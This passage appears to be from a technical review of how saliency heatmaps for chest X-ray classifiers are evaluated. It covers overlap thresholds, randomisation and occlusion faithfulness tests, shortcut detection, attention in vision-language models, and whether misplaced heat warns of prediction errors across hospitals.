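On ChestX-ray14, the median box from class activation mapping had 5.92 times the area of the annotation, so its IoU can be at most 0.17. Such a box passes a threshold of 0.1 if it contains the whole annotation, but fails at 0.25 however well centred it is. The annotations covered about 8% of the image, so a box of that size covers roughly half of the X-ray, which hardly locates the finding.

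### The threshold

The size of the box depends on the heat threshold. Qiu varied the threshold for both standard methods and compared them with PACE, a new method from the same paper. PACE multiplies the class activation map by a second map, which shows how unusual each part of the X-ray is compared with the same part of 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a network trained without disease labels.

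The table shows the share of the 984 ChestX-ray14 boxes that reached each IoU cut-off. The threshold is a fraction of each heatmap's range of values.

| Method | Threshold | Median size relative to annotation | IoU of 0.1 | IoU of 0.25 | IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 0.50 | 5.92 | 0.527 | 0.305 | 0.141 |
| Class activation mapping | 0.70 | 2.09 | 0.588 | 0.373 | 0.071 |
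| Class activation mapping | 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.586 | 0.359 | 0.059 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 2.80 | 0.569 | 0.353 | 0.123 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 1.78 | 0.581 | 0.366 | 0.073 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 1.36 | 0.578 | 0.354 | 0.053 |
| PACE | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.636 | 0.410 | 0.097 |

At an IoU of 0.1 and the conventional threshold of 0.5, Grad-CAM scores higher than class activation mapping, 0.569 to 0.527. When each method uses its best threshold in the table, class activation mapping is slightly ahead, 0.588 to 0.581. A paper could therefore report either method as better from the same heatmaps, depending on how it chose the threshold.

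Raising the threshold improves the score at the loose cut-offs but lowers it at the strict one. The boxes that reach an IoU of 0.5 are probably mostly on enlarged hearts and other large findings, which only a big box fits.

PACE's results also depend on box size. At the conventional threshold, PACE scored 0.108 higher than class activation mapping at an IoU of 0.1. When Qiu raised the threshold for class activation mapping so that the two methods' boxes were about the same size, the lead fell to 0.050. At an IoU of 0.5, PACE scored 0.043 lower with the conventional threshold but 0.038 higher at equal size. On CheXlocalize, the order of the two methods reversed at an IoU of 0.1 instead. PACE scored 0.056 lower with the conventional threshold and 0.013 higher at equal size, though the 0.013 lead was not significant.

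Comparing heatmaps at equal size is the better way to find out which one has its heat in the right place. But Qiu had to use the test annotations to match the sizes, so even these results are exploratory.

The same problem had misled researchers working on photographs. They had reported that later methods beat class activation mapping by up to 13 percentage points on the bird collection. Choe and colleagues retested five of these methods, giving every method the same annotated validation images and its own best threshold. Averaged over three collections, the best of the five was 0.2 points better than class activation mapping. Some of the newer methods spread the heat over more of the object, which produced better boxes at a fixed threshold but not at each method's best threshold.

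Finding each method's best threshold requires annotations. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* found that performance on photographs fell significantly when researchers chose the network using only class labels and the threshold using only the image. Automatically generated boxes worked about as well as hand-drawn ones for both choices. It is unclear whether they would work as well for X-rays, since a faint patch of pneumonia is much harder to box automatically than a bird in a photograph.

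### The rule for drawing the box

When a heatmap has several warm patches, the box can go around the largest, the hottest or all of them. Qiu found that the choice hardly mattered for the two standard methods. At an IoU of 0.1, the success rate varied by 0.021 for class activation mapping and 0.012 for Grad-CAM.

PACE's success rate was 0.636 with the largest patch, 0.420 with the hottest patch and 0.440 with one box around everything, a range of 0.216. Under either of the last two rules, PACE scored significantly lower than both standard methods.

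The reason seems to be that PACE's heat is split into separate patches. A box around all of its warm patches was typically 4.74 times as large as a box around the largest one, compared with 1.31 times for class activation mapping. Across 13 kinds of heatmap, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how much the box rule changed the score. Many of the 13 were variants of one another, so the exact correlation doesn't mean much, but it makes sense that the box rule matters more when the heat is more scattered.

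When a heatmap is fragmented, raising the threshold can also make the box bigger. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 should select fewer pixels, yet 58% of the PACE boxes that Qiu could measure grew. Presumably the largest patch shrank or broke up, and a different patch with a wider outline took its place. A clinician looking at the coloured overlay would see almost no change.

### How far to trust these results

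Qiu's own method, PACE, is the weakest part of the paper. Qiu used the same ChestX-ray14 boxes to choose PACE's settings (the second network, the way of combining the maps, the threshold and the box rule) and to compute its final score. Qiu later divided the patients into two halves, repeated the selection on one and scored the other. The same settings scored best, and PACE still beat class activation mapping by 0.129. But Qiu had already seen results from every patient, so this shows only that the choice is stable.

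Applying the finished method to CheXlocalize without adjustment was a cleaner test. PACE scored 0.042 higher than Grad-CAM at an IoU of 0.1 and 0.056 lower than class activation mapping. It also agreed least with the classifier's behaviour in an occlusion test, so it is better understood as a way of locating disease than as an explanation.

The results for class activation mapping and Grad-CAM are more trustworthy, because Qiu designed neither method. Arun and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with different images and a different floor. The main doubt is about the threshold of 0.5, at which the boxes from class activation mapping were far too large. Controls for boxes that large are hard to beat, and tighter boxes might have beaten theirs on more findings.

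### What to report with a score

Qiu ends with a list of what a paper should state so that others can compare its localisation score with their own. With the size of the region added, it comes to this:

- **Which images the network trained and tested on.** One method trained its localisation network on 24,716 images from the official ChestX-ray14 test set. It left out the images with boxes, but other papers keep the whole test set separate.
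- **The heat threshold and the size of the resulting regions relative to the annotations.** Across the thresholds that Qiu tried, the success rate of class activation mapping at an IoU of 0.1 ranged from 0.352 to 0.588.
- **The rule for drawing the box,** which matters most for heatmaps with several separate patches.
- **The score of a position control for each finding,** since an average can hide a finding that a fixed box would locate. This takes one extra round of scoring and no new annotations.
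- **Whether anyone used the scored annotations to choose the method or its settings.**

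## Testing whether the heatmap describes the model

Position controls can show that a heatmap's overlap with the disease isn't due to chance, but not that the heatmap reflects how the classifier works. The overlap score is computed from only the heatmap and the annotation, which an expert made without knowing how the classifier would reach its answer. A hand-painted heatmap would therefore get the same score as an identical one from the network. To test whether a heatmap is faithful to the model, researchers have to experiment on the model itself.

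### What a low or a high score could mean

Saporta and colleagues set out the problem with a thought experiment. Two classifiers are equally accurate, but one relies on the disease and the other on a confounder, a feature that merely accompanies the disease, such as a chest tube. There are also two heatmap methods, one faithful and one not. Three of the four pairings can produce a low overlap score:

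- **The classifier relies on the confounder and the heatmap is faithful.** The heatmap has exposed a real flaw, which is what developers want it for.
- **The classifier relies on the disease and the heatmap is unfaithful.** Developers might reject a good classifier because of a bad picture.
- **The classifier relies on the confounder and the heatmap is unfaithful.** Nothing works.

The score is low in all three cases, so it can't tell developers whether to fix the classifier or the heatmap method.

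Similarly, a heatmap can score high without describing the model. A method that always highlights the heart and the bottom of the lungs will overlap many enlarged hearts and effusions, whichever classifier made the prediction.

| | Faithful heatmap | Heatmap that follows anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on the disease | High overlap | High overlap |
| Classifier relies on a confounder | Low overlap | High overlap |

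In this simplified picture, a high score rules out only one of the four possibilities.

### Randomising the network

One way to test whether a heatmap describes the model is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the heatmap changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the layer nearest the output, and compared the heatmap after each step with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but could only guess on new images. If a method produced the same heatmaps for a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses as for one trained on the real diagnoses, it couldn't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

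Heatmaps from Grad-CAM and from plain gradients changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test, because their heatmaps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation traces the gradient back to the pixels and discards negative values on the way, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM heatmap. Heatmaps from both methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training.

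Integrated Gradients was harder to classify. It multiplies each pixel's difference from a blank image by an average gradient, so the heatmap partly reproduces the image. For a model with two inputs, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, but the product with the input is $(w_1x_1,w_2x_2)$. If $x_2=0$, the second value is zero whatever the weights are. Dark areas therefore stay blank, and the object's outline remains visible. In the heatmap for a photograph of a bird, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird after randomising several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had lost nearly all correlation with the original heatmap. An X-ray has a black background around the body, so a heatmap of this kind could look anatomically sensible for the same reason.

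Arun and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer test on chest X-rays. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. A method passed if

$$\overline{\mathrm{SSIM}}\big(H_{\text{trained}}(x),\,H_{\text{random}}(x)\big)\;<\;\overline{\mathrm{SSIM}}\big(H_{\text{trained}}(x),\,H_{\text{trained}}(x')\big)$$

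Here $H$ is the heatmap, $x$ and $x'$ are different X-rays, and the bars denote averages. Randomising the whole network therefore had to change the heatmap more than switching to another X-ray did.

XRAI had the highest overlap of the eight methods on both pneumonia and pneumothorax, but it failed the test on both. Its overlap was significantly higher with the trained network than with the random one, so its heatmaps depend at least partly on the weights. But the shapes of the regions that make up its heatmaps probably stay the same however the network changes, so some of what makes the heatmaps look good may come from the X-ray alone.

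Grad-CAM passed on both diseases, but so did guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that had failed in 2018. The choice of similarity measure may partly explain the different results. In the earlier experiments on photographs, Grad-CAM's heatmaps had changed about as little as those of the two failing methods, as measured by SSIM. Reporting that a method passed the randomisation test therefore means little without stating which images, similarity measure and cut-off were used.

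The task can also distort the result. If a photograph contains a single object, a method that highlights objects will give similar heatmaps for a trained and a random network, even when the trained network's heatmap is correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) avoids this by using images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. One network learns to classify the shape and another the digit, so a faithful heatmap should move from one object to the other. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. An equivalent for X-rays would use patients with two findings and check that the highlighted area moves when the target finding changes.

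*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the randomisation test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Passing it is certainly not sufficient, because a method that converted the weights into meaningless speckle would pass easily.

### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion tests faithfulness more directly. Researchers hide one patch of the image at a time and record how much the model's output changes. They then compare the resulting occlusion map with the heatmap, usually by Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if both maps rank the patches in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and negative if the heatmap tends to rank unimportant patches highly.

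An occlusion map can also misrepresent the model. If a patient has fluid on both sides of the chest and the classifier reports an effusion whenever it detects fluid on either side, hiding one side at a time doesn't change the prediction. The occlusion map is blank even though the prediction depends entirely on the fluid. And when most patches barely affect the prediction, their ranking is largely noise, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap might correlate only modestly with the occlusion map.

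Deletion and insertion tests hide or reveal many patches together. In a deletion test, researchers remove the hottest patches first and keep going until nothing is left, while recording the model's score. In an insertion test, they start from a blank or blurred image and add the hottest patches first:

$$\text{deletion}=\int_0^1 p(x_{-t})\,dt,\qquad \text{insertion}=\int_0^1 p(x_{+t})\,dt$$

Here $x_{-t}$ is the image without the hottest fraction $t$ of its patches, $x_{+t}$ contains only that fraction, and $p$ is the score. A faithful heatmap should have a low deletion value, because the score drops sharply early on, and a high insertion value. These tests work better for the two effusions, since both are eventually removed. However, most of the intermediate images are full of holes and unlike anything in the training data.

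Researchers can build synthetic images in which only one object reveals the answer, so an accurate model must have used that object. If two objects could each reveal it, researchers still have to find out which one the model used.

### Heatmaps from models that answer questions

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, used overlap scores, position controls and occlusion in one study of vision-language models. These models take an image and a written question, such as whether the heart is enlarged, and write an answer. In the process, they give each patch of the image a weight, called attention, which software can display as a heatmap.

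The study tested Google's medical model MedGemma-4B in its original form and after two kinds of fine-tuning, one that adjusted only layers 15 to 19 and one that adjusted all 34 layers. It also tested the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, the chest X-ray model CheXagent-2-3b and the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B. The positive controls, on which a working test should detect localisation, were two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM heatmaps, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50.

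The first test used 637 PadChest questions with boxes drawn by radiologists. The original MedGemma's attention had a coverage score of 0.037 for the true box, compared with 0.042 for a shifted box and 0.052 and 0.048 for two kinds of random box. The interval for the true box ran from 0.031 to 0.044, so attention covered it no better than a shifted box. The fine-tuned versions and attention from other layers showed the same pattern.

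The second test used 643 image-finding pairs from the CheXlocalize validation set. No heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines, whereas both classifiers' heatmaps did significantly better than shuffled ones on every measure. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the vision-language heatmaps are at fault, not the test. But overlap with these outlines did not distinguish the two kinds of model. The DenseNet's heatmaps had 20.9% of their heat inside the outlines, slightly less than the 21.4% for the best version of MedGemma. The DenseNet's hit rate was 37.5%, while MedGemma reached 44% to 51% with a method that multiplies attention by gradients.

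The occlusion test was more informative. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each PadChest image into a 16-by-16 grid, filled one patch at a time with the mean value, and recorded the change in the model's preference for its answer. For Qwen3-VL they used a coarser 8-by-8 grid to save memory. The last two columns of the table below give the shares of the occlusion effect and of the attention that fell inside the radiologist's box.

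| Model | Correlation between attention and occlusion | Occlusion effect in box | Attention in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, layers 15–19 tuned | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

For MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less to the answer. All the intervals excluded zero, and fine-tuning on 24 times as much data did not remove the negative correlation. Other ways of making the heatmaps didn't help. For example, Integrated Gradients had correlations of −0.21 to −0.28 with the size of the change in either direction.

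The last two columns settle part of the ambiguity that Saporta and colleagues described. More of MedGemma's occlusion effect than of its attention fell inside the box, so the heatmap made the model look less reliant on the disease than it was. Qwen3-VL's heatmap made it look more reliant than it was. About a fifth of its attention fell inside the box, the largest share of any model in the table, but hiding those patches accounted for only 3% of the occlusion effect.

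LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. A model that hardly uses the image has no visual evidence for a heatmap to show. Checking whether answers change without the image is easy and should probably come before any other test. In a related paper, *PSF-Med* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced X-rays with blank grey images and found that a larger MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, kept the same answer on 85.0% of questions, compared with 66.4% for MedGemma-4B. Swapping in another patient's X-ray changed 19.6% of the larger model's answers and 30.8% of the smaller model's. Some agreement is legitimate, since "no" is a reasonable answer to a question about disease in a blank image, but this is unlikely to explain a figure as high as 99.1%.

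The negative correlations did not recur on a second collection, VinDr-CXR, where the three versions of MedGemma had correlations between +0.053 and +0.061 on 300 questions. Together, the results better support the conclusion that attention is almost unrelated to what matters than the conclusion that it reliably points away from it.

CheXagent does not expose its attention, so Sadanandan and Behzadan compared hiding the radiologist's box with hiding a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the box had a much larger effect, by 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with blurring. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, with an interval that included zero. The same model can apparently rely on the annotated region in one dataset and not in another, so a faithfulness result from one hospital may not apply at another.

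The insertion test did little to separate the DenseNet from the vision-language models. The DenseNet's heatmap scored 0.690 against 0.666 for a random order, a difference of 0.024, and the vision-language models' differences were no larger than that in either direction. The study also does not report occlusion correlations for the two classifiers. The occlusion test, which matters most, therefore lacks a positive control, and it remains unclear whether any heatmap would have correlated with occlusion.

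### More overlap, less faithfulness

A similar test that Qiu ran on ordinary classifiers largely answers that question. For each of the 984 ChestX-ray14 boxes, Qiu hid the cells of a 16-by-16 grid one at a time, recorded the change in the class score, and correlated these changes with the heatmaps from class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and Qiu's own method, PACE. Qiu then repeated the test on CheXlocalize.

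| Classifier and images | Class activation mapping | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ChestX-ray14 | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-50, ChestX-ray14 | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.105 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, ChestX-ray14 | 0.192 | 0.177 | 0.145 |
| CheXlocalize | 0.238 | 0.197 | 0.139 |

On chest X-rays, every correlation between the heatmaps and occlusion is positive, but the agreement is loose. Selvaraju and colleagues found similarly loose agreement on photographs.

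At the conventional threshold, PACE had the highest success rate on ChestX-ray14 at an IoU of 0.1, followed by Grad-CAM and then class activation mapping. The ranking by faithfulness is the reverse. A researcher who used loose overlap to choose the best explanation would therefore have picked PACE, which described the classifier least accurately of the three.

The design of PACE explains this. It multiplies the heatmap by a map of unusual areas, which moves the heat towards disease because disease often looks unusual. But the classifier never used that map, so the heat also moves away from what the classifier relied on. More generally, adding good information about disease from outside the model can raise overlap.

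Qiu also ran a deletion test, and the ranking of the methods depended on the classifier. PACE came last on two classifiers but beat Grad-CAM on the third, and class activation mapping and Grad-CAM swapped places between the first two. Two reasonable tests of faithfulness can disagree, so if a paper reports only one, a method may look good just because of which test was chosen.

### Shortcuts that a heatmap can and cannot reveal

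Faithfulness matters most when a classifier relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied classifiers trained with a method common early in the pandemic. The COVID-19-positive X-rays came from published figures and websites, and the negative ones came from ChestX-ray14. A classifier could therefore predict the label from any systematic difference between the two sources. The classifiers did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

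Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. To investigate, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the negative X-ray, the new marker raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. In the positive one, the log odds fell by 5.63. Both changes were far larger than those from swapping random patches. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray raised the log odds by 6.57.

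The detailed figures come from individual images, but the design is excellent. The heatmap suggested a cue, and changing the cue showed that the prediction depended on it. No radiologist had to annotate anything. An overlap score would have shown only that some of the heat was outside the disease.

Testing at another hospital doesn't reliably expose shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that, even on X-rays from new hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the beam had entered from the front or the back. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospital, a network that uses it as a shortcut will still perform well on the external test.

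A coarse heatmap can miss a shortcut that a finer one shows. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compared two heatmap methods on correct positive predictions. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The other method, which traces gradients back to individual pixels, highlighted similar areas but also monitor wires, tubes and text on the film. The finer method can highlight things the classifier barely uses, so someone would still have to remove the wires and text to find out whether they affected the predictions.

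Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. Beam direction changes the apparent size of the heart, and differences in contrast between scanners affect every pixel. If a classifier picked up such a cue inside the annotated region, its heatmap could be faithful to the model and match the annotation but still be misleading.

### Forcing the heat onto the disease

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) came to doubt that training a network to keep its heat inside the annotation would make it work better at new hospitals. They had started by assuming it would, on the reasoning that heat outside the annotation is a sign of a shortcut.

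The first experiment used synthetic images with either one or two crosses. In the training images, the position of a small box in the bottom left or right corner showed the correct answer, and in the test images this rule was reversed. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got an AUROC of 0, the worst possible result. Training methods that discouraged networks from using anything outside the crosses reduced the problem. Across all the networks, IoU and AUROC rose together.

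Some networks were trained on images in which the pixels outside the crosses had been shuffled, so they had no chance to learn the box as a cue. They did well on the test images, but their heatmaps still highlighted the box, which the networks had no reason to use.

On real X-rays, the relationship between IoU and AUROC disappeared. In one experiment, the task was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the training images with pneumonia had the same beam direction. The test images reversed this. The table shows four ways of training, with IoU for two kinds of heatmap:

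| Training | AUROC | IoU, plain gradients | IoU, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pixels outside the boxes shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

GradMask penalises gradients outside the boxes. It produced the highest IoU for plain gradients, but the network detected pneumonia no better than guessing. ActDiff feeds the network the original image and a copy with the area outside the boxes shuffled, and penalises differences between its internal responses to the two. It gave the best AUROC, but its IoU fell on both kinds of heatmap. Choosing between these networks by overlap would therefore have favoured GradMask, even though ActDiff was better at detecting pneumonia.

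In a second experiment, on enlarged hearts, the hospital an image came from predicted its label. ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUROC and IoU, but simple shuffling gave the highest AUROC with an IoU close to that of ordinary training. The "annotation" was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image, so the experiment is weaker evidence about radiologists' marks. Viviano and colleagues also note that their data sets were small and the shifts between training and test images severe. Even so, their results are a good reason not to treat higher overlap as proof that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

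### Scoring a model on what it was trained to do

In a more recent version of the same idea, Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 networks on VinDr-CXR, covering seven findings. Most of them learned from a sum of two penalties:

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\alpha L_{\text{exp}},\qquad L_{\text{exp}}=1-\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P|}$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, $P$ is the warmest half of the Grad-CAM heatmap, $G$ is the area of the radiologists' boxes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second penalty. The fraction is IoP, which Faruqui and Dubey also report as one of their measures of explanation quality. That measure is therefore one minus the second penalty, which the networks were trained to reduce.

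The score comes from test images, so an improvement still shows that the networks learned to produce heatmaps that match the annotations better on new X-rays. In an example for pleural effusion, peak accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. But the score no longer provides independent evidence about the network's reasoning. Faruqui and Dubey describe the improvement as greater "spatial faithfulness", but they didn't hide any part of an image to see whether the predictions had come to depend on the annotated regions.

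A network can reduce the second penalty in at least two ways. It can start relying on the disease, as intended, or it can keep relying on something else, such as a marker or a tube. Each cell of the final grid draws on a wide area of the image, so information from a marker outside the box could reach cells inside it and produce heat there. The Grad-CAM heatmap would look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers could hide everything outside the boxes, then hide only what is inside them, and compare the effect on networks trained with and without the second penalty. Scoring the networks with a different heatmap method would also help a little.

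Raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1 also had an odd effect. The share of all the heat that fell inside the boxes increased, but IoP fell, even though the penalty rewards a higher IoP. The networks also highlighted fewer of the individual boxes. Reporting only the share of heat inside the boxes would have made the results look like steady progress.

### When location is enough

A developer could argue that faithfulness doesn't matter for a tool that only has to show where the disease is. If a radiologist has overlooked a nodule, a mark on the nodule helps, whatever the classifier relied on. A heatmap that highlights a marker in the corner of the film would not help the radiologist find the nodule, even if it were perfectly faithful. Qiu recommends PACE for finding a region that contains the disease, but class activation mapping for finding out why the classifier predicted it. By the same reasoning,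 XRAI's failure on the randomisation test doesn't rule out using it to locate disease.

This is a reasonable defence of overlap scores, but it means no longer claiming that the heatmap is an explanation. The heatmap must also be judged against networks trained on boxes or outlines, which did better in the comparison by Arun and colleagues. The software should then label the overlay as a possible location of disease, not as the reason for the prediction.

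That label might not be enough, because a coloured patch next to "pneumonia, 91%" looks like a reason for the prediction. If the patch is in a sensible location, a radiologist could easily take it as a sign that the prediction is sound. A tool that always highlighted a plausible part of the lung would give the same reassurance for a false alarm.

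## Testing whether a badly placed heatmap warns of an error

Many people hope that a doctor who sees the heat in the wrong place will doubt the prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* tells radiologists to treat it as an immediate red flag when a model gets the right answer while focusing on the wrong part of the image. This is sensible advice for finding flaws in a model as a whole, but a doctor reading one patient's X-ray needs to know whether that particular prediction is wrong. Researchers can test whether misplaced heat is a sign of a wrong prediction without recruiting any doctors. They score where the heat lies on thousands of images, then check whether wrong predictions have worse scores than correct ones.

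### What a warning has to add

Researchers call this task error detection, or failure detection. A detector scores each prediction without using the correct answer, and a hospital could review the low-scoring predictions more closely. AUROC measures how well this works. Here, it is the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random wrong one. A detector no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong predictions tend to score higher than correct ones.

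Every classifier already has one error detector, its own confidence. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested plain confidence on a wide range of medical images and found an AUROC above 0.75 on every collection. None of the more advanced scores it tested beat plain confidence consistently. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes the same pattern in large comparisons of image classifiers generally.

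Confidence does not warn of silent errors, in which the model is confident but wrong. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, name differences between the training data and the data in use as a main source of failures. A second warning would therefore be most useful when a model is used at a new hospital.

A heatmap is worth showing as a warning only if it helps doctors find errors that they couldn't find from the model's confidence alone. Suppose heatmaps are misplaced only when the probability is close to the threshold. Misplaced heatmaps would then be associated with errors, but a doctor would learn nothing from them that the probability didn't already show.

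A useful warning should also be absent when the prediction is correct. *endoExplain* (Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, 2026) studied a classifier that looks for polyps in colonoscopy images. The classifier gave 172 images that contained a polyp a score of at least 0.90, so these predictions were confident and correct. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap was outside the polyp in 50.6% of these images. A doctor who treated that as a warning would have doubted about half of the correct predictions.

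The rate depended on the heatmap method, ranging from 4.1% for Eigen-CAM to 62.2% for Grad-CAM++, although the predictions were identical. Eigen-CAM's low rate is weak evidence in its favor, because the method ignores the class score. Training also affected the rate, which ranged from 10.5% to 93.0% for Grad-CAM across nine networks on the same 172 images. The classifiers had learned almost entirely from polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

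### One test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether explanations detect individual errors better than confidence does at a new hospital, and knew of no earlier test of this. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, which comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then tested both networks on 21,834 other X-rays from that hospital, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, judging 12 findings on each X-ray (eight at Stanford).

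The main analysis covers positive calls, in which the network reports that a finding is present. Between 47% and 66% of these were wrong, depending on the network and the site. Some apparent errors at the training hospital were probably correct calls on mislabeled images, whereas the labels at the other sites came from a consensus of radiologists.

The measure of confidence was the decision margin, the distance between the probability $p$ and the threshold $t$ for a positive call, in log odds:

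$$m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a probability of 0.6 gives a margin of 1.25. Chapagai and colleagues also ran each network on a mirror image of the X-ray and recorded how much the probability changed, because an unstable prediction is more likely to be wrong.

The heatmap's score was its enrichment in the chest, the share of heat inside the chest divided by the chest's share of the image. Software outlined the lungs and heart, and the researchers drew a slightly larger region around them. They specified three hypotheses before the analysis:

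1. At a new hospital, heatmaps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest.
2. Correct positive calls have heat that is more concentrated on the chest than wrong ones.
3. Adding this heat score to the model's confidence improves error detection at new hospitals.

### How the heatmaps travelled

The heatmaps were poor at locating disease. On 520 findings at Stanford, the DenseNet's Grad-CAM heatmap had a hit rate of 0.575 and the transformer's 0.381, compared with 0.888 for radiologists who marked a single point. Over all annotated findings in Hanoi, the hit rates were 0.327 and 0.224. Most peaks in Hanoi therefore fell outside the lesion, which makes a misplaced peak a poor warning of an error.

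The first hypothesis held for the DenseNet, but only when each finding was analyzed separately. Its heat was less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. For enlarged hearts at Stanford, the median score fell from 1.935 to 1.705. Pooling all findings showed no significant change, because the mix of findings differed between hospitals. The transformer's heat became more concentrated at Stanford overall and changed in both directions in Hanoi. A hospital might use such changes to notice that its X-rays differ from the training images, but not to tell whether the predictions have become less reliable.

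A much more dangerous change was the fall in the DenseNet's sensitivity. At the same threshold, it detected 42.4% of oedema cases at the training hospital but 0.8% at Stanford. It could still rank Stanford patients by their likelihood of oedema, with an AUROC of 0.83, so the main problem was the threshold. Displaying a heatmap beside each positive call could not have warned anyone, because the model made hardly any positive calls there.

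### Adding the heat score to confidence

To test the third hypothesis, Chapagai and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions on half of the test patients from the training hospital. One used the margin and the mirror test to predict whether a call was correct, and the other also used the heat score. They evaluated both regressions on the remaining patients and at the new hospitals. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct positive calls from wrong ones.

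| Network and site | Positive calls (wrong) | Margin alone | Heat score alone | Margin and mirror test | With heat score added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, training hospital | 9,296 (5,908) | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 480 (226) | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 1,160 (656) | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, training hospital | 9,603 (6,267) | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
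| Transformer, Stanford | 679 (330) | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 1,502 (946) | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

At the training hospital, the heat score was close to chance for both networks. It clearly helped to identify errors only with the DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there the margin did better. Adding the heat score to the other two never raised the AUROC by more than 0.005, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 at any site. For the DenseNet in Hanoi, adding it significantly lowered the AUROC, by 0.023.

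If a hospital could act on only half of the DenseNet's positive calls, it could choose them by margin or by heat score. In Hanoi, 56.6% of all positive calls were false, compared with 42.1% of the half with the largest margins and 50.3% of the half with the best heat scores. Each half contained 580 calls, so choosing by margin left about 244 false calls and choosing by heat score left about 292. At the training hospital, choosing by heat score was slightly worse than keeping every call, with 64.8% false instead of 63.6%.

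Confidence was also only a modest guide to errors. About two in five of the Hanoi calls in the more confident half were wrong, and the discarded half included about 168 correct findings.

### Why the relation reversed

The heat score made the DenseNet's error detector worse in Hanoi because the score's relationship to errors was reversed there. At the training hospital, calls with more heat in the chest were slightly more often wrong after accounting for the margin and the mirror test, so the regression gave the heat score a small negative weight. In Hanoi, more heat in the chest went with correct calls, but the negative weight made the detector treat it as a sign of error.

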